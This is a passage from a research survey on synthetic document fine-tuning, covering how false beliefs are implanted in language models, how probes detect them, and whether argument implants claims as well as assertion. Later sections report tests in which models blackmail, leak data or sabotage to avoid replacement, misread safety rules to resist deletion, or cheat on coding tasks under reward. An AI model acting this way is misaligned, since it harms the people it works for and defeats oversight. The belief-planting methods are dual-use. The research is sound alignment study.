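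Once the model leaned towards one account early in its reasoning, it switched to the other at most 10% of the time. On the more plausible claims, it usually switched from the true account to the false one. The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself, and current reasoning models can think usefully for far longer. The researchers also note that reasoning training may never have rewarded models for doubting what they believe. Extra thinking did not correct this model, but the experiment did not test whether training it to doubt its beliefs would.

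More recent work also finds a gap between training and prompting. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with a single model trained to accept any fact that appears in its prompt. On simple questions, the share of the single model's answers that followed an unfamiliar false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before this training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But the SDF models kept asserting their false facts more consistently than the single model when a user asked whether they were sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

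### What the activations show

A model's answers can't fully settle whether it represents a claim as true, so researchers also look inside it. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing a statement, and estimates how likely it is that the model represents the statement as true:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer on the statement's last token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 statements about ordinary entities, such as one about whether a Colombian airline is a company or an artist. They applied it to true and false answers about each implanted claim. An implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the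 true answer as false.

Both SDF models and prompted models passed this test for most claims outside the egregious class. The prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing the test is not strong evidence of belief. The probe may detect whatever a model is currently treating as true, including a premise it has accepted for one conversation.

The researchers therefore built a stricter, adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, using labels for what was true, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This training could use any pattern that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Including implanted truths is important because otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting that a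 claim had come from synthetic documents.

This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it. Leaving out the implanted truths made the task easier, but the probe still missed every event after the cutoff and some of the earlier ones. For the other two classes, the objection that SDF leaves the model's underlying knowledge partly intact has some merit. The model behaves as though Roman concrete absorbs methane, but its activations for that claim still differ in some way from those for what it learned in pretraining.

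However, the probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. When the researchers broke its decision rule into interpretable features, those associated with conspiracy theories and "what if" scenarios counted against a statement, and those for normal or conventional things counted in its favour. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have learned partly to pick out claims that the documents presented as surprising. For the same reason, asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted claim. The style of a training text can therefore affect how a model stores a claim even when the model accepts it, and argumentative text could have its own effect.

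*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses another tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The researchers counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the lens's output. For an SDF model, these words appeared when the text concerned false facts it had not been trained on, but not when it concerned the model's own implanted fact. This agrees better with the behavioural results than with those from the adversarial probe, although counting these words would miss any doubt that does not make them more likely.

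Smith and colleagues caution that fine-tuning does not make the basic problem of attributing beliefs any easier. Researchers have to check an implanted belief with much the same methods as any other, and worries about role-play and context apply to both. Smith and colleagues suspect that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its subject, and much less on how the model acquired it. The large differences between Slocum and colleagues' classes fit that view.

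### What makes a claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was a claim's plausibility to the model before fine-tuning. They measured this by giving the model questions with two possible answers, one true and one false, and recording the log probability it assigned to the false answer. For most of their tests, a curve fitted to this number had an r² near 0.6, so prior plausibility accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

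This can confound any comparison of argument with assertion. If an experimenter trained one model on arguments for a plausible claim and another on assertions of an implausible one, most of the difference between the models could come from the claims' plausibility. People also tend to argue about claims that are open to doubt and assert those that are not, so ordinary text mixes the effect of argument with the effect of plausibility.

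The number of documents also matters. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, models already showed high belief in subtle claims and pre-cutoff events when asked directly. Belief in egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents, as did scores on the test that presents the two accounts side by side.

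Some of this effect comes from the amount of training and some from having more distinct documents. To separate the two, the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed and reused a smaller set of documents. With 2,000 documents, the model trained on each one 20 times. Belief in the more plausible claims did not fall, but belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions. That claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to mark code that reviewers should skip.

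They also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping the number at 40,000. The sets ranged from paraphrases of the universe context to documents generated from many distinct prompts for different types and ideas. Greater variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the generality tests. Berglund and colleagues had got GPT-3 to act on some descriptions of chatbots by training it on paraphrases alone. In this experiment, paraphrases alone produced a model closer to what a sceptic would expect, one that answered direct questions well but made weaker use of the claim elsewhere.

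This could put some argumentative text at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to arguing. A corpus made only of debate speeches would vary in wording but contain a single type of document. Models trained on it might answer direct questions as readily as models trained by SDF, yet use the claim less in recipes, code or budgets. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to present the arguments in as many formats as the assertions. Among other features of the documents, consistency with the universe context and direct statement of the claim helped much more than realism.

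Across the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning. They also taught one model about SDF before implanting the claims, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' account of the technique, but its belief was no weaker.

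The same pipeline can also produce conversations. A language model lists situations where an assistant could bring up the claim, develops specific ideas, and writes both the user's question and the reply. In one of these chats, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for sources on baking temperatures. The assistant calls 450°F an established standard and gives reasons such as a darker crust and faster rising. These chats worked as well as documents only when the loss covered both sides of the conversation. The researchers used chats to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and the largest of these showed some of the strongest belief they measured.

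### Effects on other beliefs

A person who came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would revise some related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. An independent researcher tested whether Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters do the same, using three of Wang and colleagues' sets of documents. One set was about cakes, another was about an invented dwarf planet, and the third claimed that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are. For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that the claim would make more likely but not guarantee, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated controls. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. A truth probe estimated the probability that each model assigned to every statement before and after training.

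The implanted claims became more probable in every case. The probability of the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. The effects on related beliefs were less consistent. In the smaller model, the probability of statements that follow from the cake claim rose by 0.27 on average, but in the larger model it fell by 0.02. Only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to related statements in the larger model, where their probability rose by 0.16 and that of their negations fell by 0.26. The smaller model's estimates for unrelated controls also shifted, while the larger model's mostly stayed the same.

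The apparent conflict with the far-reaching effects that Slocum and colleagues found in a 70-billion-parameter model may come from differences in both model size and type of test. A model making a Fermi estimate can write down the implanted claim and reason from it, while a probe measures the model's reaction to a single statement with no reasoning in between. An implanted claim may therefore influence distant questions mainly when the model can bring it up and work through the consequences. The evidence for this is thin, with only two small models and 20 statements in each group.

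Opinions seem to spread in a similarly graded way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but still shifted on a task that measured gender bias.

Training on false documents may also weaken a model's general ability to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe initially gave plainly true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than plainly false ones. Training on false claims narrowed the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. But a change of subject or style can have the same effect without any false content. Training on worked solutions to mathematical problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, although training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left it unchanged.

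*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that SDF on a single false fact weakened models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The researchers asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, were real, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability, perhaps because it had learned to tie each false fact to a visible source. All the models scored about as well as the original on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

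## Whether text that argues implants less than text that asserts

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses documents that treat their claim as settled. Documents that argue for a claim might not implant it as effectively, depending on what the argument contains besides assertion.

### The parts of an argument

An argument has premises, which its author states as fact, a link from the premises to a conclusion, and the conclusion itself. It usually also has markers of dispute, such as "I contend", and reports of what the other side thinks. This passage about Velmar, an invented town, has all of these parts:

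- Premise: "A third of car trips in Velmar are shorter than three kilometres."
- Premise: "A bus ticket costs more than the petrol for such a trip."
- Premise: "When the town made its buses free for a month in 2019, the central car parks stood half empty."
- Link: "People who drive to save the price of a ticket stop driving when the ticket is free."
- Other side: "Taxi drivers reply that the new passengers would be people who used to walk."
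- Conclusion, with a marker of dispute: "I contend, all the same, that scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic."

The premises and the link are plain assertions, and they make up 60 of the 87 words. Only the ten words in "Taxi drivers reply that" and "I contend, all the same, that" present a claim as somebody's opinion. Without the second phrase, the conclusion would read "Scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic", as it might in a textbook.

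A model trained on many such passages would learn about the half-empty car parks from the same kind of sentence that synthetic documents use. The premises should therefore implant about as well as any other assertion that appears equally often. If this inference is right, a persuasive writer's false premises could take hold even if the conclusion did not. It remains uncertain how well the conclusion implants and whether the markers of dispute weaken it.

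Even the assertions that Slocum and colleagues used were close to argument in some respects. Their universe context for the Fibonacci claim includes reasons and a reply to sceptics ("Rather than dismissing Fibonacci patterns as superstition"), but nothing in it suggests that the question is still open. Their results therefore show that a claim can take hold when the text gives reasons and answers objections, but not what happens when the author admits that the claim is in dispute.

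### Reasons to expect less, and reasons to expect more

Text that argues for a claim might implant it less than text that asserts it, because arguing marks the claim as contested. A model might learn only that advocates say the claim, or it might discount the claim if it learned in pretraining that claims after "I contend" are often wrong. Argumentative text also includes reasons and opposing views, which leaves less room to state the claim plainly.

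Argument might implant a claim more strongly than assertion does because its reasons tie the claim to other knowledge. After training on the Velmar passage, a model could bring up the claim when asked about petrol prices or parking. Reasons might also make the claim more plausible to the model. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a claim's plausibility before fine-tuning strongly predicted successful implantation, but nobody has shown that reasons in the training text have the same effect.

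The gradient formula from earlier in this report can express both predictions. A passage's loss is the sum of its sentences' losses, so its approximate effect on a later answer is a sum too:

ΔL_answer ≈ −η Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ · ∇L_answer

Here Lᵢ is the loss on sentence i, and the answer is that free buses cut traffic. Argument may implant less because the conclusion contributes less when it follows "I contend" and the taxi drivers' sentence pushes the other way, or it may implant more because the premises and the link add enough to make up for this. Researchers could measure these terms, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients of definitions and questions, but no one seems to have done so for an argument. The formula also holds only for a single small training step, so it can't predict the result of a full training run.

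Both predictions could be right. Argument could implant a claim less than assertion does when the texts are equally long, but more when they state the claim equally often. The Velmar passage states its conclusion once in 87 words, which is enough space to repeat the seven-word sentence "Scrapping bus fares would cut car traffic" twelve times.

### Changing the training documents

Slocum and colleagues did not compare argument with assertion, but they rewrote their documents in several ways that bear on the comparison. One experiment started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise these documents with a different goal each time, and found that consistency and directness mattered much more than realism.

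The benefit of directness in the experiment is a reason to expect less implantation from arguments that approach their conclusion slowly, hide it in a rhetorical question or soften it with "perhaps". But an argument need not be vague. An advocate can be blunter than a textbook, and "I contend that free buses cut traffic" states the claim in full. A vague document might mention only that Velmar's bus policy had interesting effects, which is neither a clear assertion nor an argument. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about direct arguments.

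Consistency may be a bigger problem for argumentative text. Slocum and colleagues' documents all came from one description of the world, whereas people who agree on a conclusion often disagree about the reasons. One supporter of free buses might say that most new passengers used to drive, and another that most used to stay at home. Real opinion columns could therefore contradict each other about the premises even if they all reached the same conclusion. However, the mistakes in the experiment's documents were written in the author's own voice, and a model might treat these differently from an opposing view attributed to someone else.

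Slocum and colleagues made three versions of their finished documents. One named well-known real people and institutions, one named believable invented ones, and one removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. All three implanted the claims about equally well. If the credibility of a source has so little effect, attributing a claim to the transport union may also have little effect. Attributed argument would then be almost as effective as argument in the author's own voice.

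That inference goes beyond what the experiment tested. The people named in the documents reported the claim as a finding, and the surrounding text agreed with them. None of them had a stake in the claim or faced an opponent. The experiment varied the standing of the people who asserted the claim, while a phrase such as "the union contends" changes whether the document itself asserts it.

Slocum and colleagues also replaced the technical language in their documents with everyday words. This lowered belief on some tests, particularly the one that presents the true and false accounts side by side. Both accounts are full of technical terms, so a model trained on everyday wording may have found it harder to recognise what it had learned. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, and the researchers could not tell which change lowered belief. Opinion columns and speeches mostly use everyday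 language, so if they implanted less belief than textbooks, the cause could be their vocabulary rather than their use of argument.

Slocum and colleagues found that their usual synthetic documents implanted false claims better than passages that explained the claims directly, with no imagined document around them and no special formatting. The passages were shorter, so the researchers generated more of them to match the total number of tokens. The result suggests that stating a claim flatly is not all that matters for implanting it.

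This result weakens one reason for expecting argumentative text to implant beliefs less well, because completely direct text can do worse than text that embeds the claim in a news story or a manual. It does not show that giving reasons helps, since the passages and the documents differed in format and probably in variety, and both sets treated the claim as true. Greater variety alone improved performance on tasks that used the claim indirectly.

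These experiments suggest that a marker of dispute would have only a modest effect if the argument stated its conclusion clearly and often. Apparent authority had no measurable effect, and training on many kinds of document can lead a model to repeat a claim in its answers. A larger effect is more plausible for debates, where half the text may contradict the claim. But these conclusions rest on experiments with other features of the text, none of which tested a sentence such as "I contend".

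### Arguments in the prompt

Arguments clearly affect a model's answer when they appear in the prompt, where the model can use the premises, the conclusion and the signs of dispute together.

For *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 yes-or-no questions on disputed historical, political and religious topics. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one side, 132 in all. The arguments were single plain sentences with no first person or rhetorical devices, so they resembled the premises of the Velmar passage. He tested five models, asking each question 50 times and recording the most common kind of answer.

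The arguments changed the models' answers a lot, but how much depended on how he presented them and how he asked the question. He either listed the arguments in a paragraph or wrote them as a conversation in which the model had already agreed with each one. The table shows, for two of the models, how many of the 30 questions they answered on the side the arguments supported.

| Model and form of answer | No arguments | Arguments in a paragraph | Arguments as a conversation |
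|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, "yes" or "no" | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, "I agree" or "I disagree" | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, "yes" or "no" | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, "I agree" or "I disagree" | 1 | 12 | 17 |

Even so, most answers overall stayed opposed or neutral. When asked to confirm a view with "yes" or "no", the model almost always answered neutrally, with or without arguments. More arguments did not consistently help.

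To test whether a model goes along with any text that seems to favour one side, Cisneros-Velarde replaced each question's arguments with those for another question. When Llama 3.3 70B received a paragraph of arguments about a different question in the same category, it agreed on only one question, the same as with no arguments. The content of the arguments therefore mattered. But he did not test a prompt that only stated the conclusion, so his results can't show whether arguments persuade a model more than a bare assertion would.

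They do show that premises in a prompt can shift a model's conclusion. Models are much worse at combining separate facts learned in training than facts given in a prompt, so an argument may lose some of its effect in fine-tuning unless the training text states the conclusion outright.

Slocum and colleagues' prompting experiments come somewhat closer to comparing persuasion with assertion. The best of their 20 persuasive prompts worked better on all their tests than pasting the false universe context into the system prompt. However, they tried 20 persuasive prompts but only one descriptive prompt, and a convincing prompt need not contain an argument.

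Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied longer exchanges. They asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that raised safety concerns, had them discuss each question with another model for up to ten rounds, and then asked it again. In a debate, the two models took opposite sides and could argue in any way. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as offering facts or appealing to values.

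GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after one-sided persuasion with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position much less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its position more often after a debate (44.4%) than after persuasion with facts (37.8%), so presenting both sides did not reliably make a model less likely to be persuaded. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in about 40% of cases, less often than its stated position did.

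Facts reversed 72.7% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 60.8% for appeals to values. But when GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved the rating further, by 35.6 points compared with 29.4 for facts. The choice of technique had no detectable effect on the models' actions. These results give no general reason to think that stating facts persuades models more than arguing from principles, at least in conversation.

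Geng and colleagues also had models read political books and other long texts, up to 80,000 words at a time, and then answer 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. To find out which sentences were responsible, the researchers blanked out those closest in meaning to each survey question. On a smaller set of questions and conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 86.7% of its answers with the ten closest sentences blanked out, and 90% with 200 blanked out.

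The researchers conclude that the text's broader framing shifts the answers more than specific information does. This seems to conflict with Cisneros-Velarde's finding that unrelated arguments have little effect, but a whole conservative book may make a model's answers more conservative when four or five sentences would not. The similarity measure could also have missed important premises, since a passage about personal responsibility may support a view on gun control without resembling a question about guns. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, argumentative text could shift a model's general outlook without implanting the particular conclusions it argues for.

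Arguments in a prompt do not always change a model's answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand human-written arguments for and against. They tested five models on all the questions and four more on the ten that divided the models most. Each model answered with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with a three-to-one mix, and with equal numbers from each side.

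Most answers moved in the direction of the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to remove historic statues, but they always favoured removal after the model was given the arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after it was given those against. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, its answers opposed the law every time, but adding one argument for the law cut this to 6.7%. The number of arguments on each side clearly did not alone determine the model's answers. Next-token training on conflicting texts, by contrast, tends to reproduce their proportions, so one dissenting document among four might make far less difference there.

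Each of the five models that answered the full set kept its position on some questions even when the arguments were one-sided. Many positions were already firm. In 38.6% of model-question pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side before the model saw any arguments. Arguments in a prompt may therefore fail for much the same reason that it is hard to implant egregious claims with synthetic documents.

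In a few cases, the arguments appeared to backfire. After reading only arguments against banning TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more likely to favour a ban. But Triedman and Shmatikov ran 90 trials for each question and set of arguments, so if a model's answers are close to evenly split, the difference between two sets of trials has a standard error of about 7 points. The TikTok result was also the most extreme of roughly a thousand comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

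Claude Opus 4 moved against the arguments on 26 questions, more than any other model, but a change in how often it refused to answer probably explains this. It often refused to take a position when the prompt contained no arguments, including 83.3% of the time on gun control, and it stopped refusing once any arguments appeared. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time, supports a policy 5% of the time and opposes it 15% of the time. If one-sided arguments against the policy end the refusals and leave the model 10% in favour and 90% opposed, support has doubled even though the arguments worked. A fine-tuning experiment that counts only answers in favour of a claim could be misleading in the same way.

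Slocum and colleagues' results suggest another difference between prompts and training. The true account weakened implanted beliefs most when a web search returned it, less when a confident user stated it, and least when it appeared in a system prompt. In training documents, the credibility of the named sources made no difference. The two experiments varied authority in different ways, but they give reason to doubt that whatever makes an argument persuasive in a prompt also makes it effective as training text.

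### The missing experiment

No study appears to have directly compared text that asserts a claim with text that argues for it. The closest is *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), whose dataset restates 191,817 claims in authoritative, consensus, emotional, prestige and sensationalist framings, but not in an argumentative one.

The dataset shows how hard it is to change only a claim's framing. After a language model restated each claim, a second prompt checked whether the restatement still answered the same yes-or-no question. In the consensus framing, 19% of the restatements failed this check. The sensationalist restatements averaged 36.9 tokens, compared with 21.4 for the original claims. An experiment on argument would need similar checks, because a model told to argue for "free buses cut traffic" might weaken it to "free buses may cut traffic"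 and would almost certainly write more.

A direct test could use a claim about an invented town, such as "Free buses cut car traffic in Velmar by a fifth". A model would have no earlier knowledge of Velmar, but might still expect free buses to reduce traffic. The experimenter should therefore also train separate models on the opposite claim, that free buses left traffic unchanged, and average the results. Copies of the same model would train on one of four sets of documents:

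| Training text | The claim | The premises | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Stated as fact | Stated as fact | Absent |
| Argument | "I contend that free buses cut car traffic in Velmar by a fifth" | Stated as fact and offered as reasons | Absent |
| Attributed argument | "The transport union contends that…" | Reported as the union's reasons | Absent |
| Two-sided debate | One speaker defends it and another denies it | Each speaker gives reasons | Present at equal length |

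All four sets need the same number of tokens, statements of the claim and documents of each type. The simplest way to match them is to write all four versions of each document, such as a newspaper column, council minutes or a school worksheet, from one outline. The debates need extra space for the opposing speaker, so the other sets could add neutral facts about Velmar, such as its market days, to reach the same length.

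In this design, the assertion documents contain the same premises as the arguments. Comparing the two sets therefore measures the effect of presenting the claim as open to dispute, but not the effect of giving reasons. To measure the effect of reasons, the experimenter could add a fifth set that asserts the claim and replaces the premises with neutral facts. Without this set, finding no difference between argument and assertion might mean only that the premises implanted the belief in both.

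The amount of training also matters, because after 40,000 documents a model might believe a plausible claim almost completely in every condition, which would hide any difference between conditions. Slocum and colleagues usually saw belief appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so the experimenter should test several amounts in that range.

The tests should score the conclusion and the premises separately, because a combined score could not distinguish two possible results. If argument implants the premises as well as assertion does but the conclusion less well, the markers of dispute are the likely cause. If the attributed arguments implant both less well, the model may be treating everything it learns from them as the union's opinion and discounting it. Some questions should ask about the claim directly, and others should require the model to use it, for example to plan Velmar's parking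 budget. The experimenter should count refusals and neutral answers separately.

Training on argumentative text might also change how a model answers disputed questions in general, for example by making it hedge more or take sides more readily. To control for this, the experimenter needs models that trained on the same kinds of text about an unrelated claim, such as one about fishing rules in another invented town. The effect of text form f is then

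E_f = B_f(Velmar) − B_f(unrelated)

where B_f is the percentage of Velmar questions that a model answers in line with the claim after training on text of that form about the topic in brackets. Suppose assertion gives 80% and its control 50%, while argument gives 74% and its control 56%. The models trained on Velmar differ by only 6 points, but the effects are 30 and 18 points, a difference of 12.

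The experiment would need more than one claim, because success varied so much between claims in Slocum and colleagues' work. If the difference between assertion and argument had a standard deviation of 15 points across claims, about 20 claims would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points. Models trained on one claim could serve as the unrelated controls for another. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 40,000 documents. At that price, generating four sets of 10,000 documents for each version of the 20 claims would cost about $3,200, not counting the checks or the training.

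## Documents that give reasons for values

Slocum and colleagues could test a model's factual beliefs by asking it to choose between a true and a false account of the world. That test doesn't work for values, such as the view that an AI system ought to accept being shut down, because there is no fact to check the model's answer against. Researchers instead measure whether a trained model acts on the value, preferably in situations that the training text never mentions.

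Much of this work concerns model specifications, or constitutions, which are documents in which AI companies set out how they want their models to behave. Texts about a specification can make claims about values, such as "An AI system should accept being shut down", and factual claims about a model, such as "Claude accepts being shut down". Training Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, on the second claim may make it true, which is unusual for a factual claim. The training documents often contain both kinds of claim, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of plain assertions about the model.

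### Model spec midtraining

Developers usually teach a specification through demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification asks. Demonstrations show what to do, but the same behaviour can fit several different motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle the motive beforehand by adding a stage of document training:

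1. They write a specification that describes the intended behaviour and, in most versions, explains the reasons for it.
2. After the model's pretraining, they apply synthetic document fine-tuning, with the specification in place of the universe context. The documents discuss the specification in memos, blog posts, case studies and other forms.
3. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations.

In the researchers' simplest experiment, one specification explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, as a result of valuing affordable and accessible things. Another explained the same preferences as a result of loyalty to America. The researchers trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer affordable options in art,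 transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Models that had the documents and ordinary chat training, but no cheese conversations, took on the values less strongly.

A short calculation shows how documents could have this effect. Treat the two values, A and B, as rival explanations of the demonstrations, D. Their relative probability once the demonstrations are in is

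P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. The outcome therefore depends only on the second factor, which the documents change. The formula suggests that an explanation matters most when the behaviour it explains is ambiguous, although fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation.

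The explanation apparently has to be explicit. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the research, the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and it is not enough for the two to appear together. In the passage about Velmar, the linking sentence does this by explaining why free tickets would get people out of their cars. This finding suggests that such a link adds something to a premise and a conclusion placed side by side. It also counts somewhat against the idea that reasons work only by bringing concepts together. The Decoder gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

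Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an autonomous agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations quite unlike the test.

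Training on documents and demonstrations together cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither worked nearly as well alone. A version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that uses demonstrations with written-out reasoning, cut the rates to 48% and 14%. Adding the documents matched the results of demonstration-only training with 10 to 60 times less demonstration data. However, with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of misaligned behaviour came close to zero even without the documents.

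These documents described the desired behaviour as well as the reasons for it, so the results can't show what the reasons contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison that keeps the described behaviour the same and varies only the reasons.

### Reasons compared with bare rules

Li and colleagues ran such a comparison with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasoning behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. They trained Qwen models on documents and demonstrations for each specification, using the same number of tokens each time.

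Both longer specifications reduced misalignment and what the researchers call policy misuse, compared with the bare rules. In policy misuse, a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, it might treat its own deletion as an irreversible act that its rules require it to prevent.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
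| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The comparison between subrules and reasons is the most informative, because those two specifications were equally long. In Qwen2.5-32B, reasons reduced policy misuse by 18 points and subrules by only 8. Qwen3-32B rarely misused its rules, so its results are of little use for this comparison. The demonstrations apparently also differed between specifications and included written-out reasoning, so the explanations may have worked partly through the demonstrations. The table also covers only one kind of faulty reasoning. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general advice to behave like an ethical human.

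Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons. They trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each on one of three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The first constitution gave no reasons. In the second, the rules bind the model "because this constitution assigns them". The third justified the other four rules by loyalty to America, for instance on the grounds that harmful answers would damage the trust on which America's lead in AI depends. The researchers trained each model on documents, then on demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in line with its constitution.

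All three models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely did. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with patriotic reasons talked about benefits to America. The stated motive clearly affected how the models explained their choices, but it made little difference to the choices themselves. On a test of agentic misalignment, the model with bare rules and the model with assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, while the one with reasons did so about as often as the original. This slightly favours giving reasons, but the difference could be chance because each constitution had only one training run.

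The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking their rules. When they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, all three models became about equally harmful and were about equally likely to produce arguments that the rule against harm did not apply. When they rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the assigned-rules model and the reasons model differed no more than repeated training runs did. The researchers did not run this second test on the bare-rules model.

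The constitution with assigned rules is the closest thing in this research to assigned-side advocacy. It presents its cheese preferences only as assignments, yet the model adopted them about as fully as the model that was given reasons for them. A text can therefore instil a preference while openly calling it arbitrary, at least when further training reinforces it. But the constitution also instructed the model to act on its assignments, and the reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so, whereas a debater is only assigned to give a speech.

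The content of the reasons may explain why the two groups' results differ. Li and colleagues gave separate reasons for each rule, whereas Khursheed and colleagues derived every rule from the national interest, a reason that does little to help a model decide whether a particular request is harmful. The models, training and tests also differed. Li and colleagues did four training runs for each specification, so their result is less likely to be a fluke, but they did not test whether it would hold if the model were rewarded for breaking the rules. Together, the comparisons suggest that good reasons can prevent some misreadings of a rule without making the model follow it much more firmly under pressure.

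### Reasons inside the demonstrations

A developer can also put the reasons into the demonstrations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They generated situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Although these situations closely resembled the test, training on the transcripts lowered the model's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

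The researchers next generated the assistant's responses with an extra instruction, for example to operate openly and within society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but it was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on the best of these datasets lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. All three percentages are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

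Since the assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, the difference must come from the rest of what it wrote. The amount of data does not explain it, because the researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. The first set also contained some reasons. In one published example, the assistant weighs its goals and rejects sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compares some ethical reasoning with more and better ethical reasoning.

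In another dataset, which is closer to ordinary argument, users facing ethical problems ask the assistant for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval, and the assistant gives reasons for keeping people involved. Training on about 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misalignment to roughly 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of the transcripts with ethical reasoning. The advice had this effect even though it concerned users' dilemmas and the tests put the AI itself in one.

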